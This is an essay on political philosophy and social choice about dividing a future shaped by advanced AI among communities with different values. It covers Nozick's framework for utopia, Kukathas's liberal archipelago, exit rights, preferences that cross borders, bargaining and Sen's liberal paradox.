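# Dividing the future among communities with different values, and preferences that cross the borders

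## What it means to divide the future among communities

Dividing the future among communities is one answer to deep disagreement about values. People split up the available territory or resources, and each group lives in its own part as it sees fit, so they don't have to agree on a single plan for everybody. The philosopher Robert Nozick worked out a version for human societies in 1974. More recent versions are meant for a future in which AI is far more capable than people, so that one settlement might decide, for a very long time, what happens to most of the matter and energy within humanity's reach. An AI with that much influence, or a settlement that AI enforces, would have to serve people who want incompatible things.

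People with different values might want compatible things if they knew more and thought longer. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how good the future could be after advanced AI, gives several reasons for doubt. Much present agreement concerns goods like health and wealth, which help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks what matters is getting what you want will both begin by curing diseases. But with enough power to shape lives, the first may aim for uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second would count as a loss. Reflection could also drive people apart, because small differences in their starting views could grow as they keep thinking. And many people may not want to act on what a wiser version of themselves would conclude.

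No experiment supports these arguments. Forethought grants that convergence is more likely if there are moral truths to discover, but doubts that people would act on a truth that struck them as alien. The case for division requires only that groups disagree enough that, at some point, the best future by one group's values rules out the best future by another's. Any single plan would then deny at least one group its best future.

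### Merging values

The best-known proposal for a single plan is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligent AI act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, so far as those wishes agree. In a later and plainer account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, he wrote that the AI should not intervene where people would still disagree. For example, it would stop a runaway machine from killing people but would not choose their pizza toppings.

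In the 2004 essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), agreement depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. A tenth of humanity with a strong and clear preference might cancel out 60 per cent with a weak and muddled one. CEV leaves some room for different ways of life, since the AI has no mandate on questions where people's wishes fail to cohere. But it starts from the collective, and individuals or groups get freedom only to the extent that the collective result grants it. Dividing the future reverses this order. Each group first gets a part of the future, and common decisions cover only what the groups cannot settle separately.

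### The four parts of a division

A value community is a group, possibly of one person, that wants to live or use resources by its own values. Its domain is the territory, resources or simulated world it governs. To divide the future among value communities, people must set each community's share, let it govern its own domain, give its members a right to leave, and set up something that enforces the borders.

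An unequal split of resources may suit every community better than equal shares per person, because communities may want very different things. Forethought imagines a large group with common-sense ideas of a good life and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing in the universe as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes every other galaxy humanity can reach, each gets a future close to the best it could have had. Two value systems are resource-compatible when some use of the same total resources would almost fully satisfy both. That use could be a split like this one or a mixed good. For example, people who prize bliss and people who prize wisdom might build one society whose members are blissful and wise.

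This good outcome depends on what the communities value. If each community values every additional galaxy as much as the last and has its own very specific use for it, Forethought expects no compromise to do much better than letting each keep what it already has. Similar values can even leave less room for compromise. Two people who agree that worship matters most but disagree about the deity may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The Milky Way example also depends on the common-sense majority not minding what the utilitarians do in the other galaxies.

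Self-rule means that outsiders cannot outvote a community about its own domain. Forethought warns that if the majority ruled everyone, it could ban activities that it has little use for but that a minority values highly. The majority would lose almost nothing from such a ban, so even a mild distaste might lead it to impose one.

A community that governs itself can still make a member miserable, so the proposals add an exit right, under which the member may leave and somewhere else must take them in. Survey & Range's *The Archipelago* (2026), a short blog post about the tradition, treats consent as both the basis of the whole model and its greatest complication, because persuasion, seduction and power all affect whether someone stays freely. Members who cannot ask to leave, such as infants, are a harder case. Yudkowsky raised the possibility that an AI following only each being's own extrapolated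 wishes would never let a baby grow up into an ordinary human being, since a six-month-old's mind may not contain the wish to become one.

The remaining part is a border authority, the body or AI that enforces the rules between domains and protects exit. Yudkowsky's main objection to starting from a division concerns those rules. He thought an AI that gives every individual their own wish might make sense as the final arrangement but not as the first. Nobody inside such a world could rewrite the procedure for separating people's wishes and deciding how the wishes interact, so any mistake the programmers made in it would last forever. He called the step a "one-way hatch" because a collective can later decide to divide itself, but people whom the programmers have already divided cannot undo the division.

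The objection is strongest against a division that nobody can amend. A designer could allow amendments, for example by letting all the communities vote on the border rules. But then the communities are merging their values after all, at least about the rules, and they have to settle who votes and how much each vote counts. It seems hard to divide everything, because some common decision has to come before the borders.

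### Three ways one domain can matter to another

Suppose two communities, Hill and Shore, share an island. Shore's people keep pigs in narrow stalls, and they hold dances on a day that Hill's people consider sacred. Hill's people think the stalls are cruel and the dancing is sinful.

Before the division, slurry from Shore's farms ran into Hill's stream, and a gang from one side occasionally raided the other. This is interference by matter and force. If the border authority puts up a perfect border, one that stops everything it wants to stop, the stream runs clean and the raids end. Borders suit this kind of trouble very well, and here division extends a familiar liberal rule from persons to communities. As Survey & Range retells the rule, one person's right to swing a fist ends at another's nose.

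People and ideas also cross the borders. A young man from Hill has heard about the dances and wants to move to Shore, and a preacher from Hill wants to give sermons on the beach. The authority could turn both back, but it could not do this to everyone like them without abolishing the exit right, and a right to leave means little to people who have never heard of anywhere else. So the authority has to regulate this traffic, perhaps by requiring the preacher to get Shore's permission and letting the young man go once he is of age. Whatever rules it sets, some will hurt somebody, because a community that keeps its members mainly by keeping them ignorant will lose some of them under any meaningful exit right.

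Slurry, raiders, migrants and sermons are all spillovers, meaning effects that physical things, people or messages bring from one domain into another. Hill's concern for the pigs is different. Even if the border were complete and no smell or news from the stalls ever reached Hill, the pigs would still be in the stalls, and Hill's people want them out.

Hill's people are concerned about the pigs themselves, so keeping them ignorant of the pigs' treatment would not satisfy that concern, though it may well spare them some distress. Similarly, someone who worries about a sick friend wants the friend to recover, and a pill that stopped the worrying would not fulfill that wish. A perfect border therefore stops the slurry and the raids and can regulate the migrants and the sermons, but it does not address the concern for the pigs.

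### Crossing preferences

A crossing preference is a preference about what happens inside someone else's domain, whether or not it affects the holder. The idea comes from a distinction that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). BLTC Research's *Preference*, a reference page on utilitarian ethics, defines a personal preference as one about what the holder does or gets, and an external preference as one about what other people do or get.

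Dworkin thought that a society must respect personal preferences and ignore external ones when it distributes goods and opportunities, if it is to respect people equally. He argued that counting external preferences is a form of double counting. Suppose Ann wants a scholarship and ten admirers want her to have it. If officials add up preferences, they count Ann's claim eleven times and the claim of an equally keen applicant without admirers once. Adding up preferences also disadvantages unpopular people, because their neighbours' wish to see them go without counts against what they want for themselves.

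Crossing preferences are roughly the external preferences that reach over a border. They are slightly broader, because Dworkin's definition mentions only what other people do or get, while Hill's people care about pigs, and someone might care about a forest or a ruin in another domain. Personal and external preferences can also be hard to separate. When a mother in Hill hopes that Shore will refuse to take in her son, she wants him at home with her, and she may also think life in Shore would be bad for him.

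External preferences include charitable wishes as well as meddlesome ones. Michael Winger, a lawyer who answered Dworkin in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, argued that the case for a welfare programme, or for any kind of charity, must depend on external preferences. That is slightly overstated, because the poor have personal preferences for food and shelter, and a sum of personal preferences alone could favour a welfare programme on their account. But Winger was right about why donors give, so a rule that discards external preferences would discard a donor's compassion as well as a bigot's disgust.

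The reply on behalf of the poor works less well across a border. It relies on somebody counting the victims' own preferences, but in a division each community decides how to count preferences within its own borders. Pigs in Shore cannot vote there or ask to leave. In discussing moral progress, Forethought similarly observes that many groups won better treatment by protesting and organising for themselves, which chickens cannot do. The settlement may take such victims into account only because of outsiders' crossing preferences.

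Hill's objection to the dancing is also a crossing preference, though Shore thinks the dancing harms no one in Shore. Hill's people disagree, and may believe that the dancers are ruining their souls. Some readers will think the two objections deserve different weight because only one involves a victim. Others will think that Hill's reverence should count as much as its pity, or that neither should count. The definition covers both objections without settling how much weight to give them.

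A merged plan must also deal with these preferences, but it takes them into account from the start. Yudkowsky expects that a vegan would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals under CEV. Few people would gain much from hurting animals once superintelligence has made everyone rich, so even a small minority with a strong objection should prevail. In a division, the same minority has no say in what Shore does unless the border rules provide for it or Shore agrees to a deal.

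### Bargaining across a border

The deal Hill can get depends on the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. The better a party would do without an agreement, the more it can hold out for. Forethought adds that the result of any bargaining also depends on how power is distributed among the bargainers, which can change over time.

The standard rule for choosing among possible agreements is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash. It selects the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point, (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂). Here u is a party's utility (a number for how well an outcome satisfies its preferences) under the agreement, and d is its utility without one. Because the gains are multiplied, an agreement that gives either party almost no gain usually scores low, even if the other gains a lot.

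Preferences that cross the border undermine a basic assumption of this picture. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) covers only the simpler case in which neither person can affect the other without the other's consent. A perfect border creates that case for slurry and raids, but not for preferences about what happens on the other side. When Shore's farmers shut another hundred pigs in stalls within their own domain, they make things worse by the values of Hill's people. How well Hill does without an agreement therefore depends on what Shore would do without one, and Shore can choose that to influence the bargain.

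Forethought gives an example of extortion. Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed. Alice can profit from the threat without carrying it out, and people who would never make such threats could lose most of what they own. Forethought is unsure whether all the parties could accept a legal system that reliably prevented this, or whether such a system would last.

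In a friendlier version, Hill offers something Shore wants in return for opening the stalls. Forethought calls such exchanges moral trade and has high hopes for them, because a party that cares little about a practice should be willing to give it up for little in return, even when another party cares a lot. The terms need some care, though, because if Hill compensates Shore for each pig, Shore has a reason to breed more.

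## Nozick's framework for utopia and Kukathas's liberal archipelago

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) imagines people who can choose from scratch whom to live with, whereas Hill and Shore already exist when somebody draws a border between them. Most of the book defends a minimal state, which protects people against force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does nothing else. Nozick worried that nobody would fight for something so modest. In Part III he argues that the minimal state is also the best setting for people who want to build utopias, and he intends this argument to convince even readers who reject his theory of rights.

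### Worlds that anyone may leave

In Nozick's thought experiment, you can create a world by imagining it and fill it with living people or people who never existed. Every rational inhabitant has the same power, so anyone who dislikes your world can imagine another one and move there, and the inhabitants of that world can leave it in turn. Nozick asks whether this process ever stops. He uses "association" for a world that all its inhabitants may leave and "east-berlin" for one that some of them may not. An association is stable when none of its members can imagine another association that they would rather live in and that they believe would last.

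An association is stable only if no group of its members could leave together and all do better on their own. For example, if you imagine yourself as an absolute monarch with a thousand servants, the servants would do better in a copy of your world without you, so they will move there and leave you with nobody to rule. People would also leave behind any small group they would be better off without. Nozick adapted this stability condition from economics, where an allocation is in the core of an economy if no group of people could all do better by trading only among themselves.

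Free exit also determines what each member gets. Suppose some fishers are considering admitting a cook whose work is worth ten baskets of fish a week to them. They would give her at most ten. If they offer six, another association that values her cooking just as much would gain by offering seven, and the bidding continues until it reaches ten. The associations cannot agree to keep her pay down, because she can always imagine one more association that has not joined the agreement. She ends up with what economists call her marginal contribution, the difference her presence makes to the others.

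There are exceptions. Members can live by some other rule, such as equal shares, but only if they all accept it, because any dissenter can leave. Members can also give away part of their share. And a person may gain more from living among others than the others give up by having her there, since company and friendship need not be a sacrifice for anyone.

Nozick has to stop you from imagining people whose strongest wish is to be your slaves, because they would never leave. He therefore rules out worlds in which such a wish follows from your description, and worlds in which you give people a past that you know will cause it. Real communities face no such ban, and they shape what children want as part of bringing them up.

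Nozick does not prove that any stable association exists. For example, if an association of n people produced n² units of goods and shared them equally, each member would get n units, so everyone would keep leaving for a larger association. Nozick admits that game theorists have only partly solved problems of this kind and that his is harder than theirs.

The model's most important feature for preferences that cross borders, though, is that its worlds barely interact. One association affects another only by drawing away some of its members. People choose whom to live with and on what terms, but the model does not cover what they might want for the inhabitants of a world they have left. If it shows that free exit gives people what they want, it shows this only for their preferences about their own world.

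### From imagined worlds to real communities

Nozick calls the model's real-world counterpart the framework. It is a wide range of communities that people can enter if the members admit them, leave if they wish, and shape as they like. He lists four ways it falls short of the model. First, we cannot create the people we would like to live with, so a community may never attract enough members to survive. Second, communities come into conflict and need ways to defend themselves and settle disputes. Third, finding out about other communities and moving to them takes time and money. Fourth, some communities may keep their members ignorant of the alternatives to stop them from leaving.

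Nozick leaves these problems to a central authority. Its main task is to stop communities from invading each other or seizing people and property. It also judges disputes that communities cannot settle peacefully and enforces each person's right to leave.

The right to leave raises questions that Nozick does not answer. May a young woman leave if her community paid for her medical training because she agreed to practise at home? May a father leave his family behind, or a thief leave before his punishment? How much property can a leaver take along? Nozick says only that the principles will be complicated. He thinks children raise even harder questions, but he does say that they must somehow learn what alternatives the world offers, even if their parents would rather they did not hear about a community of great sexual freedom a hundred miles away.

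Nozick also says little about who would control the authority. He wants people to be able to improve the details of the framework over time, while the rule that membership is voluntary stays fixed. This partly meets Yudkowsky's worry about a division that nobody can amend, but it leaves open who makes the amendments. Econlib's *Subversive Innovation*, an essay on putting the framework into practice, raises the related difficulty that people who want to force one way of life on everybody live among everyone else and vote.

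A community within the framework can be as illiberal as its members agree to make it. It may ban books, regulate sex or share all income equally, and it need not let members opt out of its rules while staying. Nozick denies a nation the same freedom, partly because people in a small community cannot avoid seeing what offends them, whereas people in a nation may only know that it goes on somewhere. That knowledge can make a person very unhappy, but in his view it is not harm. Earlier in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he objects to making someone worse off just to spare other people's envy. He compares this to forbidding mixed-race couples to walk hand in hand because the mere knowledge of it upsets others.

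This is a good answer to people who want relief from knowing something unpleasant, but Hill's people want to help the pigs. The hand-holding example is easy partly because the couple hurt nobody. Nozick is less sure about what people may do in plain view. He asks whether a village majority may ban nudity on the public street and, if it may, why it could not also make everyone wear a badge showing that they have given to the needy. He leaves the question open because he does not see how to answer it.

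### Three kinds of utopian

Nozick sorts people with a vision of the good society by what they want from everyone else. Imperialistic utopians would force everyone into one pattern of community. Missionary utopians want to persuade everyone to live in one pattern, but would not force them. Existential utopians want a particular pattern to exist and last, so that those who like it can live that way.

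An existential utopian who values Hill's sacred day is content if Hill keeps it. A missionary tries to persuade Shore to keep it too, and an imperialist uses force. According to Nozick, existential utopians can support the framework wholeheartedly, and missionaries will support it too, though they won't especially admire the variety it allows. He expects only imperialists to oppose it, as long as some people disagree with them.

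People can support an arrangement without getting what they want from it. A missionary may think the framework offers the best terms available and still have to watch Shore dance on the sacred day for the rest of her life. In *The framework for utopia*, a detailed study of Nozick's argument, Ralf Bader separates people's preferences about their own association from their preferences about other people and about the framework itself. The framework can satisfy even imperialists' preferences about their own association, since they may run it as they please so long as they leave the neighbours alone. But it disappoints the preferences that missionaries and imperialists have about other people whenever those people see things differently. If the groups are divided by who gets everything they want, the line therefore falls between the existential utopians and the other two, not where Nozick put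 it.

Bader argues that the framework can be a meta-utopia, a setting in which every community is a utopia for its own members, though it is not itself a utopia. He thinks it can be one even if the wishes of imperialists and missionaries go unmet. A utopia has to be best for each person in it, he argues, so it can take account only of preferences that could in principle all be satisfied together. Preferences about other people's communities fail this test, because satisfying one person's may frustrate another's. He takes preferences about one's own community to be the largest set that passes without arbitrary exceptions.

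I doubt that the test sorts preferences so neatly.

Some preferences about other people are compatible, for example if everyone on the island hopes that nobody anywhere goes hungry, and preferences about one's own community can conflict. Bader describes an association that cannot survive without a certain member who would rather live elsewhere, so either he or the others will be disappointed. In the model the others could imagine a replacement for him, but real communities can only draw on people who exist.

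### Someone who wants a practice to exist nowhere

None of the three types quite fits a woman in Hill who wants no pig anywhere to live in a narrow stall. She would accept many different patterns of community, not just one, provided that none of them includes the stalls. She resembles the imperialist if she would use force and the missionary if she would not. But she can't be satisfied, as an existential utopian would be, with living in a community without stalls, because that doesn't help the pigs in Shore.

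Under the framework, she can try to persuade Shore's farmers, pay them to stop, or refuse to trade with them. She can also boycott anyone who trades with them, which Nozick considers legitimate. She cannot send an inspector unless the stalls violate a right that the central authority enforces everywhere.

So the list of rights determines which practices are forbidden everywhere. If Shore raided Hill for captives, the authority would have to free them, whatever Shore's values were. But Nozick would let an adult sell himself into slavery, so someone who wants no slavery anywhere would not fully get her way. The rights of imagining and leaving belong only to "rational" creatures, by which Nozick means those with whatever properties give humans their full rights. He declines to say in this part of the book what those properties are, but pigs presumably lack them.

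Bader shows that the argument for the framework could not supply the list. Its only test is whether the people who now exist are in the associations they like best. By that test, a community could reach utopia by killing its dissatisfied members, or by brainwashing them until they were happy where they were. The argument also does not settle who owns what, though the authority must prevent communities from seizing each other's assets. Nozick can answer these objections with the theory of rights in the first two parts of his book. He answers the economist Amartya Sen in a similar way, by letting rights fix some matters before anyone's preferences count. But the framework then stops being common ground for people who disagree about rights, as the woman in Hill and the farmers in Shore do.

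### Kukathas's archipelago

In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas starts from a more minimal foundation, with freedom of association as the fundamental principle of a free society. For him, this includes the freedom to dissociate, so people who cannot in good conscience accept a group's terms may leave it. He compares a free society to an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, rather than a hierarchy under one supreme authority.

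A group that respects the freedom to leave may be thoroughly illiberal in other ways. Kukathas accepts that some communities will leave children illiterate, arrange their marriages or refuse them ordinary medical care. Andrew Norton's review *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021) contrasts this position with that of the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka. Kymlicka values toleration because it serves something more basic, people's ability to choose and revise their way of life. That reason no longer applies when a group denies its girls an education, but Kukathas still has a reason to tolerate the group because he treats toleration as basic in its own right.

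Norton gives two grounds for leaving such groups alone: respect for liberty of conscience and the preservation of peace. A further ground is that the people who intervene may be wrong. An authority that can intervene in any community has to judge which consciences deserve respect. If the rulers of one island judge badly, their subjects may find refuge on another, but nobody can flee from an authority that rules all the islands. For much of the twentieth century, for example, Australian officials took Aboriginal children from their families, often believing they were rescuing them. Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005) notes Kukathas's open sympathy with some forms of anarchism, though he allows the state some role.

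Kukathas offers the woman in Hill even less than Nozick does. Nozick's authority would at least protect the rights of human beings in every community. In Kukathas's archipelago, outsiders who learn that parents in another community are keeping a sick child from a doctor may argue with the parents or refuse to deal with them, but they may not step in.

An appeal to conscience also supports protecting people inside the group. In *Living According to Conscience* (2021), Baccarini and Perhat share Kukathas's aim of protecting conscience but argue that his theory fails to do so, because each community may enforce its own worldview on its territory and dissenters can only leave. If a daughter in Hill loses her faith, she must keep the sacred day until she leaves. If she cannot leave, the arrangement protects her elders' consciences by overriding hers.

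### Who can really leave

The feminist political philosopher Susan Moller Okin pressed this objection in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). In many traditional groups, girls get less schooling than boys, grow up expecting to serve a family, and marry young. A woman with little education, no property, small children, and relatives who will disown her can hardly use a formal right to leave, so the right gives the least help to those who need it most. Okin also pointed out that someone who cannot credibly threaten to leave has less influence over how the group treats her while she stays. Many women want to stay, keep their religion and relatives, and be treated more fairly.

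Kukathas (2012), in *Exit, freedom, and gender*, opens his discussion of exit with Raden Adjeng Kartini, a Javanese noblewoman who wrote in 1899 that she could break the old traditions if it were not for a stronger bond, her love for her parents. Education or money would not have weakened that bond, and it would be odd to say that her parents violated her right to leave merely because she loved them. But the example also supports Okin, because love was not Kartini's only obstacle. Her family had taken her out of school at about twelve and kept her at home, as custom required for girls of her rank.

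Kukathas also denies that having a lot to lose by leaving makes a person unfree to leave. He is partly right. An heir who would forfeit a large estate by moving away is still free to go, because he could feed himself without it. But if Okin's mother of three leaves, her children may go hungry. It seems more reasonable to ask whether the leaver can reach a tolerable life than how much she gives up, and by that standard the mother may not be free to leave.

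Kukathas grants that the substance of the right to leave depends partly on the leaver's status within the group and on the society she would enter. Without entering her community, an authority could do a lot to make that society easier to join by running shelters, paying for travel and guaranteeing a place to live. This would help a woman who has no money and nowhere to go, but not one who cannot read and has never heard of the shelters. Someone would have to go into the community to teach her, which is the kind of interference Kukathas wants to prevent. Nozick, who wanted children to learn about the alternatives, would have to allow some of it.

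A person who leaves one community also needs another to accept her. Freedom of association includes the freedom to refuse company, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exclude and the right to exit as separate rights. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a hypothetical association whose members shun a single family and ostracise any white neighbour who refuses to join in. Each member does only what liberal rules permit, but together they create something like apartheid and leave some people unable to escape the group's power. In Nozick's model, an outcast could always imagine another world, but on a real island with two communities, she needs one of them to admit her. A right to leave and be received somewhere therefore requires more than either philosopher provides, because the border authority must either make some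 community accept people it does not want or keep a place of its own that accepts everyone.

### Whether staying is consent

Philosophers have disagreed about whether people who have somewhere else to go consent to a community's rules by staying. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates reasons that a man who has seen how Athens runs its affairs, and who could leave with his property, has agreed to obey its laws by remaining. David Hume's classic reply, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), is that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume argues that saying the peasant consents by staying is like saying that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule because he could jump into the sea.

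Kukathas asks for less than Socrates did. In the article *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), he treated staying in a group as sufficient evidence that members accept its authority. His later book describes a Malay fisherman's wife who has never weighed up other ways of life and does not want one. She did not choose her life, but he thinks she is free because nobody makes her live against her conscience.

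That seems right about her, but her neighbour may long to leave and be unable to afford it. From outside, the two women look the same because both stay. Bader argues, using Nozick's model, that when moving is hard, an association may be stable even though its members can imagine a better one. Their staying is therefore evidence of a preference only if they could leave without loss or difficulty. No real community meets that condition, but the authority could get closer to it by offering every adult the fare and a year's rent. It would then learn something from who accepted.

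Even if leaving were easy, that would not show how people formed their preferences, and it would come too late for someone who has already built a life in a community. Nozick concedes that telling someone not to join a community is fairer than telling her to leave after she has spent decades there and its rules have changed. He suggests that newcomers write compensation for such changes into their contracts and use the money to move, but people born in the community never signed a contract. Contracts can also be used to keep members in, since Nozick's theory of rights allows a community to hold a member to a promise to stay. But Bader observes that by the standard of Nozick's utopia, the promise is irrelevant once she would rather live elsewhere, and keeping her there is coercion.

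Some crossing preferences depend heavily on consent. If Hill's people worry that Shore is holding its dancers captive, good evidence that the dancers stay willingly should reassure them. It will not reassure those who think that dancing on the sacred day ruins the soul, because they believe it harms willing dancers just as much.

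## Sen's two readers and the limits of protected choice

Even if everyone on the island lives where they want to, and nobody raids or pollutes anybody else, Hill and Shore can still end up with an outcome that both like less than another they could have had. Sen (1970) found the source of this problem in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, studying individuals rather than communities. He proved that a society cannot always leave people's private affairs to them and also respect every preference they all share.

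### One copy of a book

Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does.

Prude would most like nobody to read it. If somebody must, he would rather suffer through it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read the book, but he would like it even more if Prude had to. He thinks it would be a waste if nobody read it. From best to worst, they rank the outcomes like this:

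- Prude: nobody reads, Prude reads, Lewd reads.
- Lewd: Prude reads, Lewd reads, nobody reads.

What a person reads is usually their own business, so Sen gives Prude and Lewd each a protected choice. Prude's preference decides between Prude reading the book and nobody reading it, and Lewd's preference decides between Lewd reading it and nobody reading it. Sen then adds the Pareto principle, under which society must not choose an outcome if everyone prefers the same available alternative.

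1. Prude prefers that nobody reads the book to reading it himself, so his protected choice rules out "Prude reads".
2. Lewd prefers reading the book to nobody reading it, so his protected choice rules out "nobody reads".
3. Both prefer that Prude reads it than that Lewd does, so the Pareto principle rules out "Lewd reads".

No outcome is left, because another outcome beats each one. "Nobody reads" beats "Prude reads", which beats "Lewd reads", which beats "nobody reads". Each man's own ranking is consistent. The circle appears only when society tries to respect both men's protected choices and the preference they share.

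### The general theorem

The problem goes well beyond this book. Sen considered methods for getting from people's rankings to a choice for society, and he set three conditions:

- The method must produce a choice whatever rankings people happen to have. Economists call this condition "unrestricted domain", which has nothing to do with territory.
- The method must respect the Pareto principle.
- At least two people must each be decisive over at least one pair of outcomes. Someone is decisive over a pair if society may not choose the outcome they like less while the other one is available.

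No method meets all of them. Suppose Prude is decisive over the outcomes x and y, and Lewd is decisive over two other outcomes, z and w. Prude ranks the four w, x, y, z from best to worst, and Lewd ranks them y, z, w, x. Prude's protected choice puts x above y. Both men prefer y to z, so y goes above z. Lewd's protected choice puts z above w. But both men prefer w to x, so w must also go above x, which makes the ranking circular. In the book example the two pairs share an outcome, so the argument is one step shorter. If both men were decisive over the same pair, disagreeing about it would be enough to produce a contradiction.

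Sen's condition on liberty is very weak. The proof needs only two people with one protected choice each, and Sen's examples of such choices were the colour of a person's own walls and whether they sleep on their back or their belly.

Later work suggests that redefining freedom or preference does not easily remove the conflict. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican* derives a version of it for republican freedom, which the philosopher Philip Pettit had compared with Sen's idea of freedom. People may also understand the same event differently, as Hill and Shore do with the dancing, and some hoped that allowing for this would soften the paradox. According to the science site Mapping Ignorance, the philosopher Hun Chung proved that rights and the Pareto principle can still conflict.

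### Two domains in place of two readers

A travelling band has time for one concert on the island. Hill's people think its music is corrupting and would prefer no concert. If there has to be one, they would rather have it in Hill, where the audience will sit through it unmoved, than in Shore, where people will love it. Shore's people would enjoy a concert of their own, but they would enjoy the thought of Hill having to listen to one even more. Their last choice is no concert.

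Each community decides whether to host the band or send it away. Hill refuses, Shore accepts, and the band plays in Shore. Nobody has broken a border rule or lost any self-rule, yet both communities would have preferred a concert in Hill.

When people have crossing preferences, protecting every domain can lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another. This does not show that the protection is wrong. If the border authority ordered Hill to host the band, Hill would prefer the result to the concert in Shore, but it would lose the power to refuse. Someone who values that power may reasonably accept the concert in Shore. Sen himself concluded that a person with liberal values may have to give up the Pareto principle.

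The conflict disappears if people care only about their own domains and have nothing to trade. Each community then picks what it likes best at home, and no change could please everyone. If Shore's farmers care about nothing in Hill, the Pareto principle also doesn't help the woman in Hill who wants the pig stalls gone, because the farmers like the stalls and don't share her preference for closing them.

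Money can create a case in which both communities prefer a deal that protected choice alone won't produce. Suppose Hill would pay to have the stalls opened, and Shore would open them for the money. Both communities then prefer the deal to the present situation. But Shore would rather take the money and keep the stalls closed, and Hill would rather have the stalls opened without paying. If each simply decides its own affairs, Hill will not pay and Shore will not open the stalls. The moral trades Forethought hopes for therefore need something beyond protected choice.

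### Discounting meddlesome preferences

One might object that Prude and Lewd should mind their own business. The economist Julian Blau made this complaint precise without measuring how strongly anybody feels. Prude ranks "nobody reads" first, "Prude reads" second and "Lewd reads" last. The gap between his first and last choices, which concerns Lewd's reading, contains the gap between his first and second, which concerns his own. His preference about Lewd's reading must therefore be the stronger of the two. In *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures* (2007), the economist Kotaro Suzumura credits Blau with bringing this idea of ordinal strength into the theory of social choice. Lewd also cares more about Prude's reading than about his own. In the two-person examples above, the circle cannot arise unless both people meddle in this sense.

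Should society discount the meddler's rights or the meddler's preferences? According to *The Distribution of Rights in Society*, which proposes a different weakening, Blau weakened the rights to make them fit the Pareto principle. If Prude and Lewd both forfeit their protected choices by meddling, only the Pareto principle is left, and it rules out Lewd reading the book. Lewd then loses the freedom to read a novel in private because of what he hopes will happen to Prude. This would be even stranger between communities. Hill could lose its protected choices because its people care more about Shore's pigs than about some matter at home, while a community that cared about nobody else would keep all its protected choices.

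Sen took the other route, and Suzumura worked out its logic. A "liberal" individual, in their sense, asks society to count only those of his preferences that fit with other people's protected choices. He never has to give up his preferences about his own affairs. Craven (1982) shows how this works with the two readers. If Prude is liberal, he does not ask society to count his preference for nobody reading the book over Lewd reading it, because that is Lewd's decision. He also cannot ask it to count his preference for reading the book himself over Lewd reading it, because he still prefers nobody reading it to reading it himself, and those two preferences together would imply the one he gave up.

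Without that preference, the Pareto principle no longer rules out "Lewd reads", so Lewd reads the book. A single liberal is enough, even in a large society, because the Pareto principle applies only to unanimous preferences and one abstention breaks unanimity. Suzumura's proof also requires that people's protected choices not contradict each other.

This restores consistency, but Prude and Lewd would both still rather have Prude read the book. The best reason for ignoring their agreement is that their motives are incompatible. Prude wants to keep the book from Lewd, and Lewd wants to see Prude squirm. According to Suzumura, one lesson Sen drew was that it seems unsound to apply the Pareto principle regardless of people's motives. Sen (1996) later argued in *Rights* that the paradox can also change how we interpret "preference" and "unanimity".

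That reasoning is convincing for the band, since little is lost by ignoring Shore's wish to annoy Hill. It is much less convincing for the pigs, because a test based on ordinal strength cannot distinguish pity from spite. Dworkin's proposal to ignore external preferences has the same difficulty.

Saari and Petron (2019), in *Negative Externalities and Sen's Liberalism Theorem*, limit the protected choices differently. In one of their solutions, a person is decisive only if their choice does not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This sounds reasonable for slurry. But if outsiders' disapproval also counts as an externality, Shore may dance on the sacred day only if its neighbours don't strongly disapprove, and communities could restrict each other's freedom by becoming easier to offend.

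### Letting people waive their rights

Perhaps Prude should read the book. The philosopher Allan Gibbard argued in 1974 that people may use their rights or bargain them away as they see fit. In *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics*, Karni calls these rights alienable, meaning that the holder can give them up.

Prude does better to waive his protected choice and read the book himself. If he insists on his right and refuses, Lewd will read it, and Prude likes that outcome least. Waiving the right breaks the circle and gives Prude his second choice. Lewd has no reason to complain, since he gets his favourite outcome.

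This is a strong reply, because a right that its holder could never trade would often be worth less to him. But Gibbard's method uses people's rankings to determine who would gain by waiving a right, and a person can have a reason to make a promise without making it. Prude may think it beneath him to bargain about what he reads, and if society still treats his right as waived, it overrules a decision that was his to make.

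The legal philosopher Alon Harel and the economist Shmuel Nitzan proposed that Prude and Lewd exchange rights. Prude would decide whether Lewd reads the book or nobody does, and Lewd would decide whether Prude reads it or nobody does. Prude would then keep the book from Lewd, and Lewd would make Prude read it. Suzumura objects that letting one man decide what another reads is paternalism rather than liberalism. He also constructs a case in which rights that were consistent before an exchange contradict each other afterwards.

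The charge of paternalism seems hasty if both men consented. People who join a monastery let somebody else decide what they read, and liberals do not usually stop them. The exchange is more troubling if it is permanent, or if one party had little choice about making it. Someone who promises to read one book also gives up much less than someone who lets another person decide what he reads.

### Rights as limits on what people may do

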